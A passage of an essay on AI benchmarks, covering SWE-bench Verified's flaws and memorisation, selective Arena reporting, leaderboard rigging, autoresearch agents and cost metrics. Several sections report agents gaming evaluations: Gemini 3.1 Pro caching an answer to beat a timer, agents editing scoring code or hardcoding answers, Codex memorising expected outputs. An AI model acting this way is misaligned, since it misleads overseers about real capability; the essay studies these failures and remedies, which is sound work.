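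Another problem with the equation is that the comparison is mainly sensitive to score inflation that affects some models more than others. If targeting raised every model's performance on one benchmark by the equivalent of 0.3 units, the equation could fit the scores just as well with the benchmark's difficulty set 0.3 units lower, and the models' estimated capabilities would hardly change.

Other results in the paper are better evidence that gains are general. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, a single number per model accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. The same number accounted for 85% of the variation in task length, which other researchers had measured on a separate set of software tasks. Individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62% of it, and SWE-bench Verified predicted task length less accurately than guessing the average would have. Some of these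 comparisons involve only about a dozen models.

Companies' models also have particular strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. If they are right, targeted work improves performance more in its own field than elsewhere.

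### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

An average over 19 benchmarks can hide serious problems with one of them. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version.

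The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests relied on a function named "get_annotation" that the problem report never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the task description covered one bug, but the tests checked for three.

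The flaw rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI chose 138 tasks that a strong model found difficult. But the 82 flawed tasks are still about 16% of the full set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 84%, only slightly above the record. To score much higher, a model would have to pass tests for which the task description gives too little information.

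A model can use memorized information to fill gaps in a task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the software's developers had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, with up to 15 rounds of questions. All three reproduced details of some fixes. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. These models had evidently seen some of the answers in training. The fixes are in public code that AI developers commonly use as training data, so they may have been included without any intent to raise the score. OpenAI gives no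 estimate of how many points memorization added.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found less memorisation. It later retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some were unfairly hard, while others had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

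Even so, broken tasks can't account for the whole rise. Human reviewers, who were stricter than the automated part of the audit, counted 249 broken tasks, or 34% of the total. If models had gone from failing all of these to passing all of them, that would explain 34 of the 57 points. At least 23 points came from tasks the audit did not find broken, although memory may have helped with some of those too.

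### Private testing and the choice of results

Chatbot Arena relies on users' votes, so it has no fixed answers to memorise, but companies can still report their results selectively. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the results they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

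Picking the highest-rated of many versions inflates the score even when all the versions are equally good. If chance gives each version's rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and the remedy is to measure the chosen version again with new votes.

Meta advertised a high Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked much lower. Voters may have preferred the experimental model's answers, but people could learn little from those votes about the model they could download. Wohnig and colleagues also mention allegations that Llama 4 gained from paraphrased test questions in its training data, but they present no evidence, and Meta denied training on test sets.

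The choice of tests can matter as much as the choice of model version. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how scores changed on an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. At first Astra scored 61 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. The company changed the tests in the index twice over the next week, which erased Fable's lead and left both models at 53. It had good reasons for the changes, which included removing a saturated test and raising the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45% to discourage memorisation.

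### How many tasks would a developer have to target?

Training on one task only slightly changes a model's total score on a leaderboard that combines dozens of tasks, which can make such a leaderboard seem hard to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would need to train on to put a given model in first place. They treated the leaderboard as an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates, so training on a task is like bribing a voter to rank your candidate first.

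The number of tasks a model would need to train on to top a leaderboard depends on how the leaderboard combines results. Gordienko and colleagues had scores for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. To come first, the median model would need training on 13 tasks if the leaderboard used average scores, and 22 if it used the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats, averaged over tasks. For MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the medians were 16 subjects under average scores and 44.5 under the mean win rate.

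Large gains on a few tasks count in full towards a model's average score, but once a model beats every rival on a task, further gains there don't raise its win rate. Suppose a model scores 70% on each of ten tasks and the leader scores 80% on each. If training on a task raises the model's score there to 100%, it needs to train on only four tasks to catch up, since (4 × 100 + 6 × 70) / 10 = 82. Now suppose the leaderboard uses average win rates, and the model beats 50% of its rivals on each task while the leader beats 95%. Training on eight tasks would raise the model's average to only 90%, so it would need nine to catch up.

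These figures describe what a developer could do, not what any developer has done. A model that already ranks near the top would usually need fewer tasks to reach first place than the median model. The calculation assumes that training on one task has no effect on the others. If the training did carry over, fewer tasks would be enough, but some of the improvement would be real.

### Work outside the benchmarks

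A more direct approach is to give models work that somebody needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

That index uses the Rosetta Stone method with different units. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable scored 174, then a record, and the commentator Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Astra matches that score.

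OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The comparison was slightly uneven, since Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. OpenAI also said that Astra passed more than twice as many tasks as Fable on a benchmark of legal work. Two models that tie on a general index can therefore score very differently on a particular kind of professional work, at least on tests that one of the developers chose to report.

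Users' reactions to Astra are weak evidence, but they suggest what high scores can miss. Zvi's early review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback. He describes a model that can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. An automatic grader can check whether a number is correct much more easily than whether it was worth reporting.

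Models show a similar weakness on long office projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models must complete projects using thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks. This standard is severe, because a model fails if it misses one detail. The stronger models usually met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources.

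Benchmark scores were already a poor guide to this kind of work a year earlier. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that in October 2025 the best AI agent in a trial of real freelance projects produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. By then the best models were solving about three quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Today's models are much more capable, so the 2.5% figure is out of date, but it shows how much benchmark scores and results on real work can differ.

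Targeted gains seem to carry over best to work that resembles a benchmark, where the request is clear, the model has the material it needs, and software can check the answer. Much of programming is like this, and the evidence of carry-over is strongest there. For research, analysis and long office projects, a large improvement in general capability probably still helps, but a lead of a few points on an index is weak evidence of which model will do the job better. An organisation choosing between two models with such close scores would learn more by trying both on a few of its own past projects.

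## What happens when an AI agent does research against a written objective?

The effect of a benchmark on research is easier to isolate when an AI agent does the work than in a human-led laboratory, where cheaper chips, fashion and personal judgement also affect what people work on. An agent is a model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results without a person approving each step. Its research objective can be a function in code, so an experimenter can change only that function and compare what the agent finds.

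### The loop

Most of these experiments build on autoresearch, a short program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. A person supplies some code to improve, a scoring script that the agent cannot edit, and written instructions. In Karpathy's version, the code trains a small language model for five minutes, and the score is its loss on text it has not seen. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, used a typical version of the loop:

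1. The agent reads the current code and earlier results, and picks one idea to try.
2. It edits the code and saves the new version.
3. It runs the experiment and records the score.
4. If the score improved, it keeps the new version. Otherwise it restores the old one.
5. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out or about 15 experiments in a row bring no improvement.

This is hill climbing, as in the SmolLM3 trials, except that the SmolLM3 team chose its own criteria for improvement and could change them partway through.

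### Nine objectives on one test bed

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, replaced Karpathy's single objective with nine. For each one, the agent looks for a program p that solves

minimise Target(p), subject to L(p) < 1.05 and Resources(p) within set limits

Target is the resource to reduce, such as the number of parameters. L is the model's loss on unseen text in bits per byte, and its limit of 1.05 is slightly worse than the starting program's result. The other limits mostly stop the agent from reducing one resource by greatly increasing another.

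Chen and colleagues compared six ways of organising an agent's search, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They also tested TPE, a conventional method that only tunes preset options. Each search had a budget of 100 experiments, each with up to ten minutes of training on one chip. The table gives the best result for each objective in the Opus 5 group. These results come from separate searches, so no single program achieved them all.

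| Objective to minimise | Starting program | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50.3 million | 13.2 million |
| Training tokens needed to reach the quality limit | 399 million | 152 million |
| Parameter updates needed to reach the limit | 761 | 267 |
| Training time needed to reach the limit | 600 s | 210 s |
| Operations per training token | 239 million | 52 million |
| Peak training memory | 44.0 GiB | 0.37 GiB |
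| Memory held for each user request | 33,790 KiB | 1 KiB |
| Time to generate 512 tokens after a one-token prompt | 465 ms | 50 ms |
| Time to generate 512 tokens after a 1,536-token prompt | 642 ms | 29 ms |

Different objectives led the agents to different ideas. To save parameters, they stored one block of layers and ran it eight times, with a separate learned adjustment on each pass. To save memory during requests, they made several layers share data that each layer would normally store separately. To save training memory, they had the training algorithm keep one running statistic for a whole row of numbers instead of one for each number. Some of these examples come from extra searches with looser or tighter quality limits.

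Chen and colleagues catalogued 32 such findings, while Karpathy had reported two changes to the model's design from his search for lower loss. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of more objectives, since the Arena team ran more than 100 searches. Many of the findings also resemble published methods. Still, the objectives probably explain the differences between their results, because the agents began with the same program and data each time.

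The result for request memory shows what a quality limit can miss. After processing 2,048 tokens, the winning program holds 1 KiB of data, which is half a byte per token. That is too little to record which tokens they were, so the model must discard or drastically compress nearly all of the earlier text. It still meets the quality limit, presumably because the last few words are usually enough to predict the next one fairly well, but a chatbot built this way would quickly forget how a conversation began.

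### Do the discoveries transfer?

Chen and colleagues gave a new agent a library of the discoveries and asked it to improve quality instead of efficiency, with up to an hour of training per experiment. The best program lowered the loss from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte with the same number of parameters. Its design drew on ten recorded ideas from searches that aimed to reduce parameters, tokens, updates or training time.

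The gains from the individual ideas did not simply add together. None of the 56 valid programs in the first round beat the starting program, but all 25 in the last round did. The team did not run an equally long search without the library, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the earlier discoveries.

Whole programs transferred less well than ideas. The team took six programs that agents had optimised in ten-minute runs and trained them for an hour. At the half-hour mark, one designed to use few tokens needed 43% fewer than the starting program to reach the same quality. After an hour, however, all six were behind the starting program, so the ten-minute scores were a poor guide to longer runs. Some had learning rates that fell almost to zero within half an hour, which suited a short test but left the model unable to learn much afterwards.

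### Constraints, budgets and research history

Chen and colleagues also varied the quality limit while an agent minimised parameters. These are the results for their simplest method, Sequential Search, which keeps one program and changes it step by step.

| Quality limit (bits per byte) | Parameters in the best program | Its loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 26.5 million | 1.0195 |
| 1.05 | 18.9 million | 1.0497 |
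| 2.0 | 0.7 million | 1.9963 |

In all three cases the agent used almost all of the loss it was allowed. A second method, Beam Search, stopped at 1.50 when the limit was 2.0, so agents do not always come this close to the limit. But an objective that rewards only efficiency gives an agent no reason to improve quality beyond what the limit requires.

The effect of the budget per experiment is less certain. Under a loose quality limit of 2.0, the team divided 20 chip-hours into 60 experiments of 20 minutes, 30 of 40 minutes, 15 of 80 minutes or 12 of 100 minutes. The shortest experiments produced the smallest model, with 123,272 parameters, but its loss was 1.99. The 80-minute experiments produced one with 11.5 million parameters and a loss of 1.06. Chen and colleagues caution that training time, the number of experiments and model quality changed together, so the comparison does not show which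 budget is best.

One study of research history started searches from programs that agents had already optimised for a different objective. A second search cut the computation of a program with few parameters by 34% while keeping the program small. When the second search targeted training time instead, that time fell by 21% but the number of parameters rose by 25%. These are selected examples, and no matching searches were run from the original program, so they show that gains can build on each other but not how often they do.

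An agent's conversation history can also keep it from making progress. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, describe a run in which several agents tried to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens of a billion-token budget. The agents then kept declaring their solutions optimal, and restarting them didn't help because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. In 98% of the last 1,500 sessions, the agents didn't try to run or edit anything.

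### Simple and complex searches

Sequential Search came second overall in the Arena with both models, ahead of several more elaborate methods. TPE, which other researchers had earlier applied to Karpathy's original objective, came last.

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 18 machine learning tasks. They gave six agents the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same tools, so that only the search strategy differed. A greedy hill climber improved results by an average of 0.192, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst possible score to the best. The most complex strategy, a tree search that can branch off from earlier versions, averaged 0.193.

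The averages are similar, but scores on individual tasks differ widely. On a privacy task, the hill climber scored 0.575 and the tree search 0.482. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, the hill climber scored 0.003 and the tree search 0.113. Zou and colleagues argue that greedy search works well when many small changes help, and stalls when most changes bring no gain. They built an agent that starts greedily and branches out once progress stops, and it averaged 0.208. This only weakly supports their explanation, because they tested the new agent on the same tasks that had led them to the idea.

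Lotfi and colleagues worried that a field of human research that keeps only immediate gains will miss ideas that become useful later. FML-bench suggests that this depends on the problem. A greedy search may lose very little when there are many small improvements to find.

### Metric fixation at Amazon

Unlike the Arena team, companies often don't know exactly what they want to minimise. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this during twelve weeks of using agents to improve Amazon's book recommendations, which they describe in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*.

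One of their systems sorts millions of books into groups, then smaller groups within those, and so on. Its main score was

0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

where L1, L2 and L3 measure how similar the books in a group are at each of the first three levels. The agent discovered that it could raise the score by allowing more groups. Smaller groups contain more similar books, but at the deeper levels many groups ended up with only one book, which made them useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation: the agent faithfully improves the score without asking whether it is the right one.

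The team restricted the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. It also tried three more general remedies: reporting several measures to the agent, explaining why each one mattered, and having people inspect the results between runs. All three helped limit the problem, but none made the agent question the score. In more than 150 experiments, no version met the team's targets for similarity, consistent genres and group size at the same time.

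The researchers made the main changes of direction. On its own, the agent had roughly doubled the score, from 0.348 to 0.691. The researchers then had it work only from the books' content, and the score fell to 0.633. The agent could no longer regain the lost score by adding groups, because the researchers now required consistent genres too. They concluded that more tuning would not help and combined content with data on customers' behaviour, which raised the score to 0.735. They also decided to handle the remaining conflict between the targets in a separate step outside the model, a change the agent had no way to propose.

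Amazon's other system, however, shows that an agent can suggest a new direction, at least while the objective stays the same. The score was how often a customer's next purchase appeared among six recommended books. When progress stalled, a second AI agent told the first that it had "an input representation problem", and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments. The first agent also noticed that 83% of the books had no recommendation data and built a substitute from their text, although nobody had asked for this and it did not count toward the score. It could notice this gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

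Chandran and colleagues say that this second system could not suffer from metric fixation because it had a single score. That seems too generous, because a single score can be the wrong one, and without a second measure nobody would notice. The researchers had not yet checked either system's score against what customers did.

### Engineering optimisers

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models as agents, three times on each of 36 research and engineering tasks, then classified each model's best solution to each task. Of these 252 solutions, 111 added several known techniques to a standard approach, 16 exploited a shortcut in the evaluation, and only three were novel. The novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, none of which was the top scorer. One of these solutions treated predicting a video's next frame as a problem of tracking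 how the image moves.

The study's description of agents as "engineering optimizers" seems fair for these tasks. Hong saw the same reuse of existing ideas in Epoch AI's own work, and *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 219,655 AI-generated research ideas, which did not appear to expand the frontier of science much. But every task in *Beyond Final Scores* supplied working code and a score to improve, so an agent had no reason to prefer a new method to a good combination of old ones. The study also had no human comparison, and engineers with a few hours and the same instructions might not have produced many new methods either. The count of three may be slightly low, because people reviewed only the solutions that an AI classifier had marked as novel.

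An agent's notes can carry shortcuts from one task to another. In one test in *Beyond Final Scores*, models wrote down lessons from one task and used them on the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking". The next task was to speed up a standard calculation, and the model computed the answer during the warm-up, then returned the stored copy when the timer was running. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the calculation was no faster.

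### Rules against invalid gains

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a published AI paper, reproduces its main result and tries to beat it. It improved on 105 of 125 papers, in about five hours each on average. In early trials, agents raised scores by invalid means more often than the researchers had expected, for example by changing the test or writing the expected answers into the code.

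The team responded with seven rules. An agent must not change the metric's settings, edit the scoring code, make up outputs, or gain on the main measure by doing much worse on others. It must not train on test data or alter the dataset. Under the seventh rule, the agent lists constraints specific to the paper, such as how much past data a forecasting model may use, before it proposes anything. It then checks every idea against the rules.

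Much of this relies on the AI policing itself, and *AutoSOTA* doesn't report how many violations still got through. The rules also don't forbid trying many versions and keeping the one that does best on the test. Some of the reported improvements are as small as 0.02% or 0.11% and could easily be luck.

Changing the objective can work better than forbidding ways to exploit it. Askarbekuly and colleagues asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, to identify the Quran verses recited in 258 imperfect transcripts. At first the agents could see every example and its expected answer. In each of its three runs, Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into its code, largely to memorise answers, while Claude Code wrote in none. Codex's error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's.

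The team then scored the solutions on examples the agents had not seen, told the agents it would do so, stopped showing them the expected answers when they failed, and separated the runs from each other. The memorising disappeared, and so did Codex's large lead on the visible examples. Codex's underlying method still worked better than Claude Code's on new recordings. The team made all four changes at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most, but together they removed the reason to memorise without banning it.

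Selecting agents on a score doesn't always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote their own code and were kept if they earned a higher grade. On a different kind of task, making small programs run faster on a chip, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for a later one, compared with 39% for a version designed by people. The grade didn't measure reward hacking, and nobody has identified which rewrites reduced it.

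### How much of this applies to human-led laboratories?

The findings about constraints probably transfer best to human teams. A team that had to minimise parameters and could let the loss rise to 2.0 would also find that a much smaller model qualifies. But people would probably ask why anyone wanted such a bad model, because they bring aims that nobody wrote into the objective, and they can stop the project.

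People sometimes reject a measure, as Amazon's researchers did and as OpenAI did when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. But a laboratory controls only its internal scores. It cannot change the standards of reviewers, customers and investors, just as an agent cannot edit its scoring script. Being able to question a measure is of limited use to people whose careers depend on it. The language researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed distrusted leaderboards but still had to satisfy reviewers.

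AI agents search faster than people and follow the written objective more literally, so they are likely to find a loophole sooner. How often agents take shortcuts is therefore a poor estimate of how often human researchers do.

The Amazon project already mixes the two, with people writing the objective and agents running the experiments. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could also write the objective, by asking it to create a benchmark for other research agents. Working alone, the agent produced one that was far too easy. Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in making it, scored 98 out of 100. When a person specified in one sentence that the benchmark should test whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5 scored 83. When the agent had detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources, Opus 5 scored 66. Detail helped less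 on a second subject, recognising research ideas that had already failed, where the score fell only from 91 to 84. The result for the agent working alone comes from a single run, but it suggests that agents are still much better at improving a score than at deciding what to measure.

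## Which cost measures do developers use, and what does each reward?

In the Auto-Research Arena, agents had to minimise one resource, such as memory or training time, without letting quality fall below a limit. AI companies face a similar trade-off, because a model often scores higher if it can work on a question for longer, but every extra token costs money. According to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle between cost and capability* (2026), business customers were increasingly worried about their AI bills when Opus 5 came out, and the model's effort setting lets them choose how much work it does on a task.

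### Score as a function of spending

In July 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed measures that combine score and cost. The review starts from a curve, s(x), the score a system reaches after using an amount x of money, tokens or time. The table covers five of the measures.

| Measure | Formula | Research it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s(x₀), for a set budget x₀ | Anything that raises the score within the budget |
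| Spending at fixed score | The smallest x for which s(x) reaches a target s₀ | Cheaper ways to do what models can already do |
| Cost-of-pass | C / R, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success | Cheap attempts, even unreliable ones |
| Returns to spending | Change in s divided by change in log x | Methods that keep improving the result on a large budget |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest x at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget | Agents that remain better value than people as budgets grow |

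A single number describes a system well enough if its score stops rising after a little spending, but the choice of measure matters more when the score keeps rising.

### Fixed budgets and maximum effort

Most published scores are for a fixed budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how much the budget matters. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced earlier text with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

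| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

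These gains are probably larger than a user would see. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most of the benchmarks. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems.

Newer models did better on large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They didn't always need fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. A measure of spending at a fixed score would therefore miss much of the progress between generations, since the two models' costs can't be compared on a task that the older model never completes.

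The token budget can also change how fast AI appears to improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cybersecurity task would take a human if a model has an 80% chance of completing it. For models released over the previous year, the trend in this length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The larger budget raised one model's estimate from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

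A laboratory judged under a small token budget has little reason to develop a method that pays off only after millions of tokens. With no limit, it can raise its score just by using more tokens. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives each model's highest score across effort settings, but not the resources used to reach it. OpenAI did report the time per task for one computer-use benchmark, where Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75.

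Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* plots scores against cost at each effort setting. On one coding benchmark, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of the more expensive Claude Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task. This kind of chart rewards developers for matching an existing result at lower cost, which a table of maximum scores does not.

Higher effort can also make the result worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* notes that Opus 5's score fell at the highest setting on two coding evaluations. Cheng-Yuan Lee, whose coding benchmark also grades whether a change is as small as possible, explained that at high effort the model tends to rewrite surrounding code when only a small fix is needed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs that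 compared effort levels.

### Returns to spending

Charts of score against spending usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each step to the right multiplies the spending instead of adding to it. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains, a straight line on such a chart means that the cost grows exponentially with each point gained. The line has the form

s = a + b log₁₀ x

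where b is the number of points gained each time spending grows tenfold. To gain one more point, a developer must multiply its total spending by 10^(1/b). If the average gain on FrontierMath followed a straight line, b would be 11.7. One more point would then take 22% more tokens, and ten more points about seven times as many.

A laboratory that wants a higher b would look for methods that make good use of a long run, such as better ways to check work and recover from mistakes. But b is only the slope, so it does not reflect the starting level. A model that improves from 10% to 30% has a higher b than one that improves from 80% to 90% over the same increase in budget, though most users would prefer the second. OpenAI's Noam Brown recommends that evaluators report the whole curve, which avoids this problem (*Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, 2026).

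### Cost-of-pass

In 2024, leaderboards mostly ranked AI agents by accuracy alone. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared three elaborate published agents with simple alternatives on 164 short programming problems. One alternative ran the model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until its program passed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best published agent, and one of the three published agents cost over 50 times as much. The paper argues that even researchers who don't care about cost should control for it, because otherwise they can't tell whether higher accuracy comes from a better design or from more attempts.

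Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and accuracy in one number. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, a user who keeps trying needs an average of 1/R attempts, so a correct answer costs

C / R

Suppose a user can choose between two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
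| Cost-of-pass | $0.20 | $1.11 |
| Expected cost of a single attempt, if an undetected error costs $5 | $2.60 | $1.50 |

Model B is more accurate, but model A has a much lower cost-of-pass. If the user makes only one attempt and doesn't notice errors, the expected cost is C + (1 − R) × L, where C is the cost of the attempt, R is the probability that it succeeds, and L is the cost of an error. Model B has the lower expected cost when an error costs $5, and the two models break even at $2.25.

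The rankings differ because cost-of-pass treats checking for failure as free. Checking is nearly free for a program with good tests, but not for a legal memo. If checking each attempt costs k, the formula becomes (C + k) / R, and B becomes cheaper once k exceeds about $1.03, roughly a minute's work for someone paid $60 an hour. Cost-of-pass therefore favours cheap, unreliable models most where software can do the checking.

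The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 50%, but trying again doesn't help. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost separately for each problem and assume that the user hires a human expert whenever that is cheaper.

On this measure, small models were cheapest for two-digit addition, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were cheapest for hard maths. For problems from a 2024 maths competition, the average cost per problem was $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini available and $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, including the cost of the expert where needed. A model that costs more per attempt can cost less overall if the cheaper model rarely succeeds.

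Majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer wins, brought no saving on any of the six datasets. Three votes cost three times as much as one, so they lower the cost per correct answer only if the success rate more than triples, which is impossible for a model that already succeeds half the time. A laboratory judged by cost-of-pass would have little reason to work on voting, even though voting can be useful when nobody can check the answers.

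Real agents can differ in cost as much as the two invented models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents on 300 web tasks. One used Claude Sonnet 4 and completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while the other used GPT-5 and completed 42% for $171. The first agent therefore spent about $13 per completed task and the second $1.36. The agents also used different software to control the browser, so the models alone may not explain the gap.

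### Falling prices and rising bills

To track prices over time, researchers usually fix a score and find the cheapest model that reaches it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, did this for three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), a set of competition maths problems known as AIME, and SWE-bench Verified. They took token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. They then fitted the equation

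log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit function, ln(s / (1 − s)), stretches scores near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to get. β₂ is how fast the price changes at a fixed score. The main analysis left out any model that was worse than an earlier one on both price and score, because a user who cared only about those two things would not choose it.

The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7 a year on AIME, which the paper summarises as 5 to 10 times. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but it came from only 13 data points and had a 90% confidence interval of 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the coding data are consistent with no fall in price.

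These estimates are close to or below the bottom of the range of 9 to 900 times a year that Ben Cottier of Epoch AI gave in a 2025 talk (Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*). Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why their results differ from earlier work by Cottier's team. The most important for users is that the earlier work tracked the price of a token. Newer models often use many more tokens per question, so the cost per question falls more slowly than the token price.

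Part of the fall came from competition and better chips. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition should keep profit margins low. They then adjusted for a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. The remaining fall was a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data.

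Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record holders.

Both trends can hold because the first tracks the cheapest model that reaches an old score, while the second tracks the model with the best score at any price. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which inference becomes 10 times cheaper, but the next small gain in performance needs 100 times as much inference. Matching last year's record then costs a tenth of what it did, while setting a new record costs 10 times as much as setting the last one did.

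On GPQA-Diamond, the yearly improvement was about half as fast when the analysis held cost constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the other two benchmarks. So some of the science gains coincided with higher spending, though the analysis can't show how much of the improvement the spending caused.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* gives two possible reasons for rising bills. A model may use more computation for the same work, or people may give it larger tasks that would also have cost more to give to a person. Larger tasks can't explain the trend in *The Price of Progress*, where the tasks stayed the same, but they probably matter a great deal for companies' bills.

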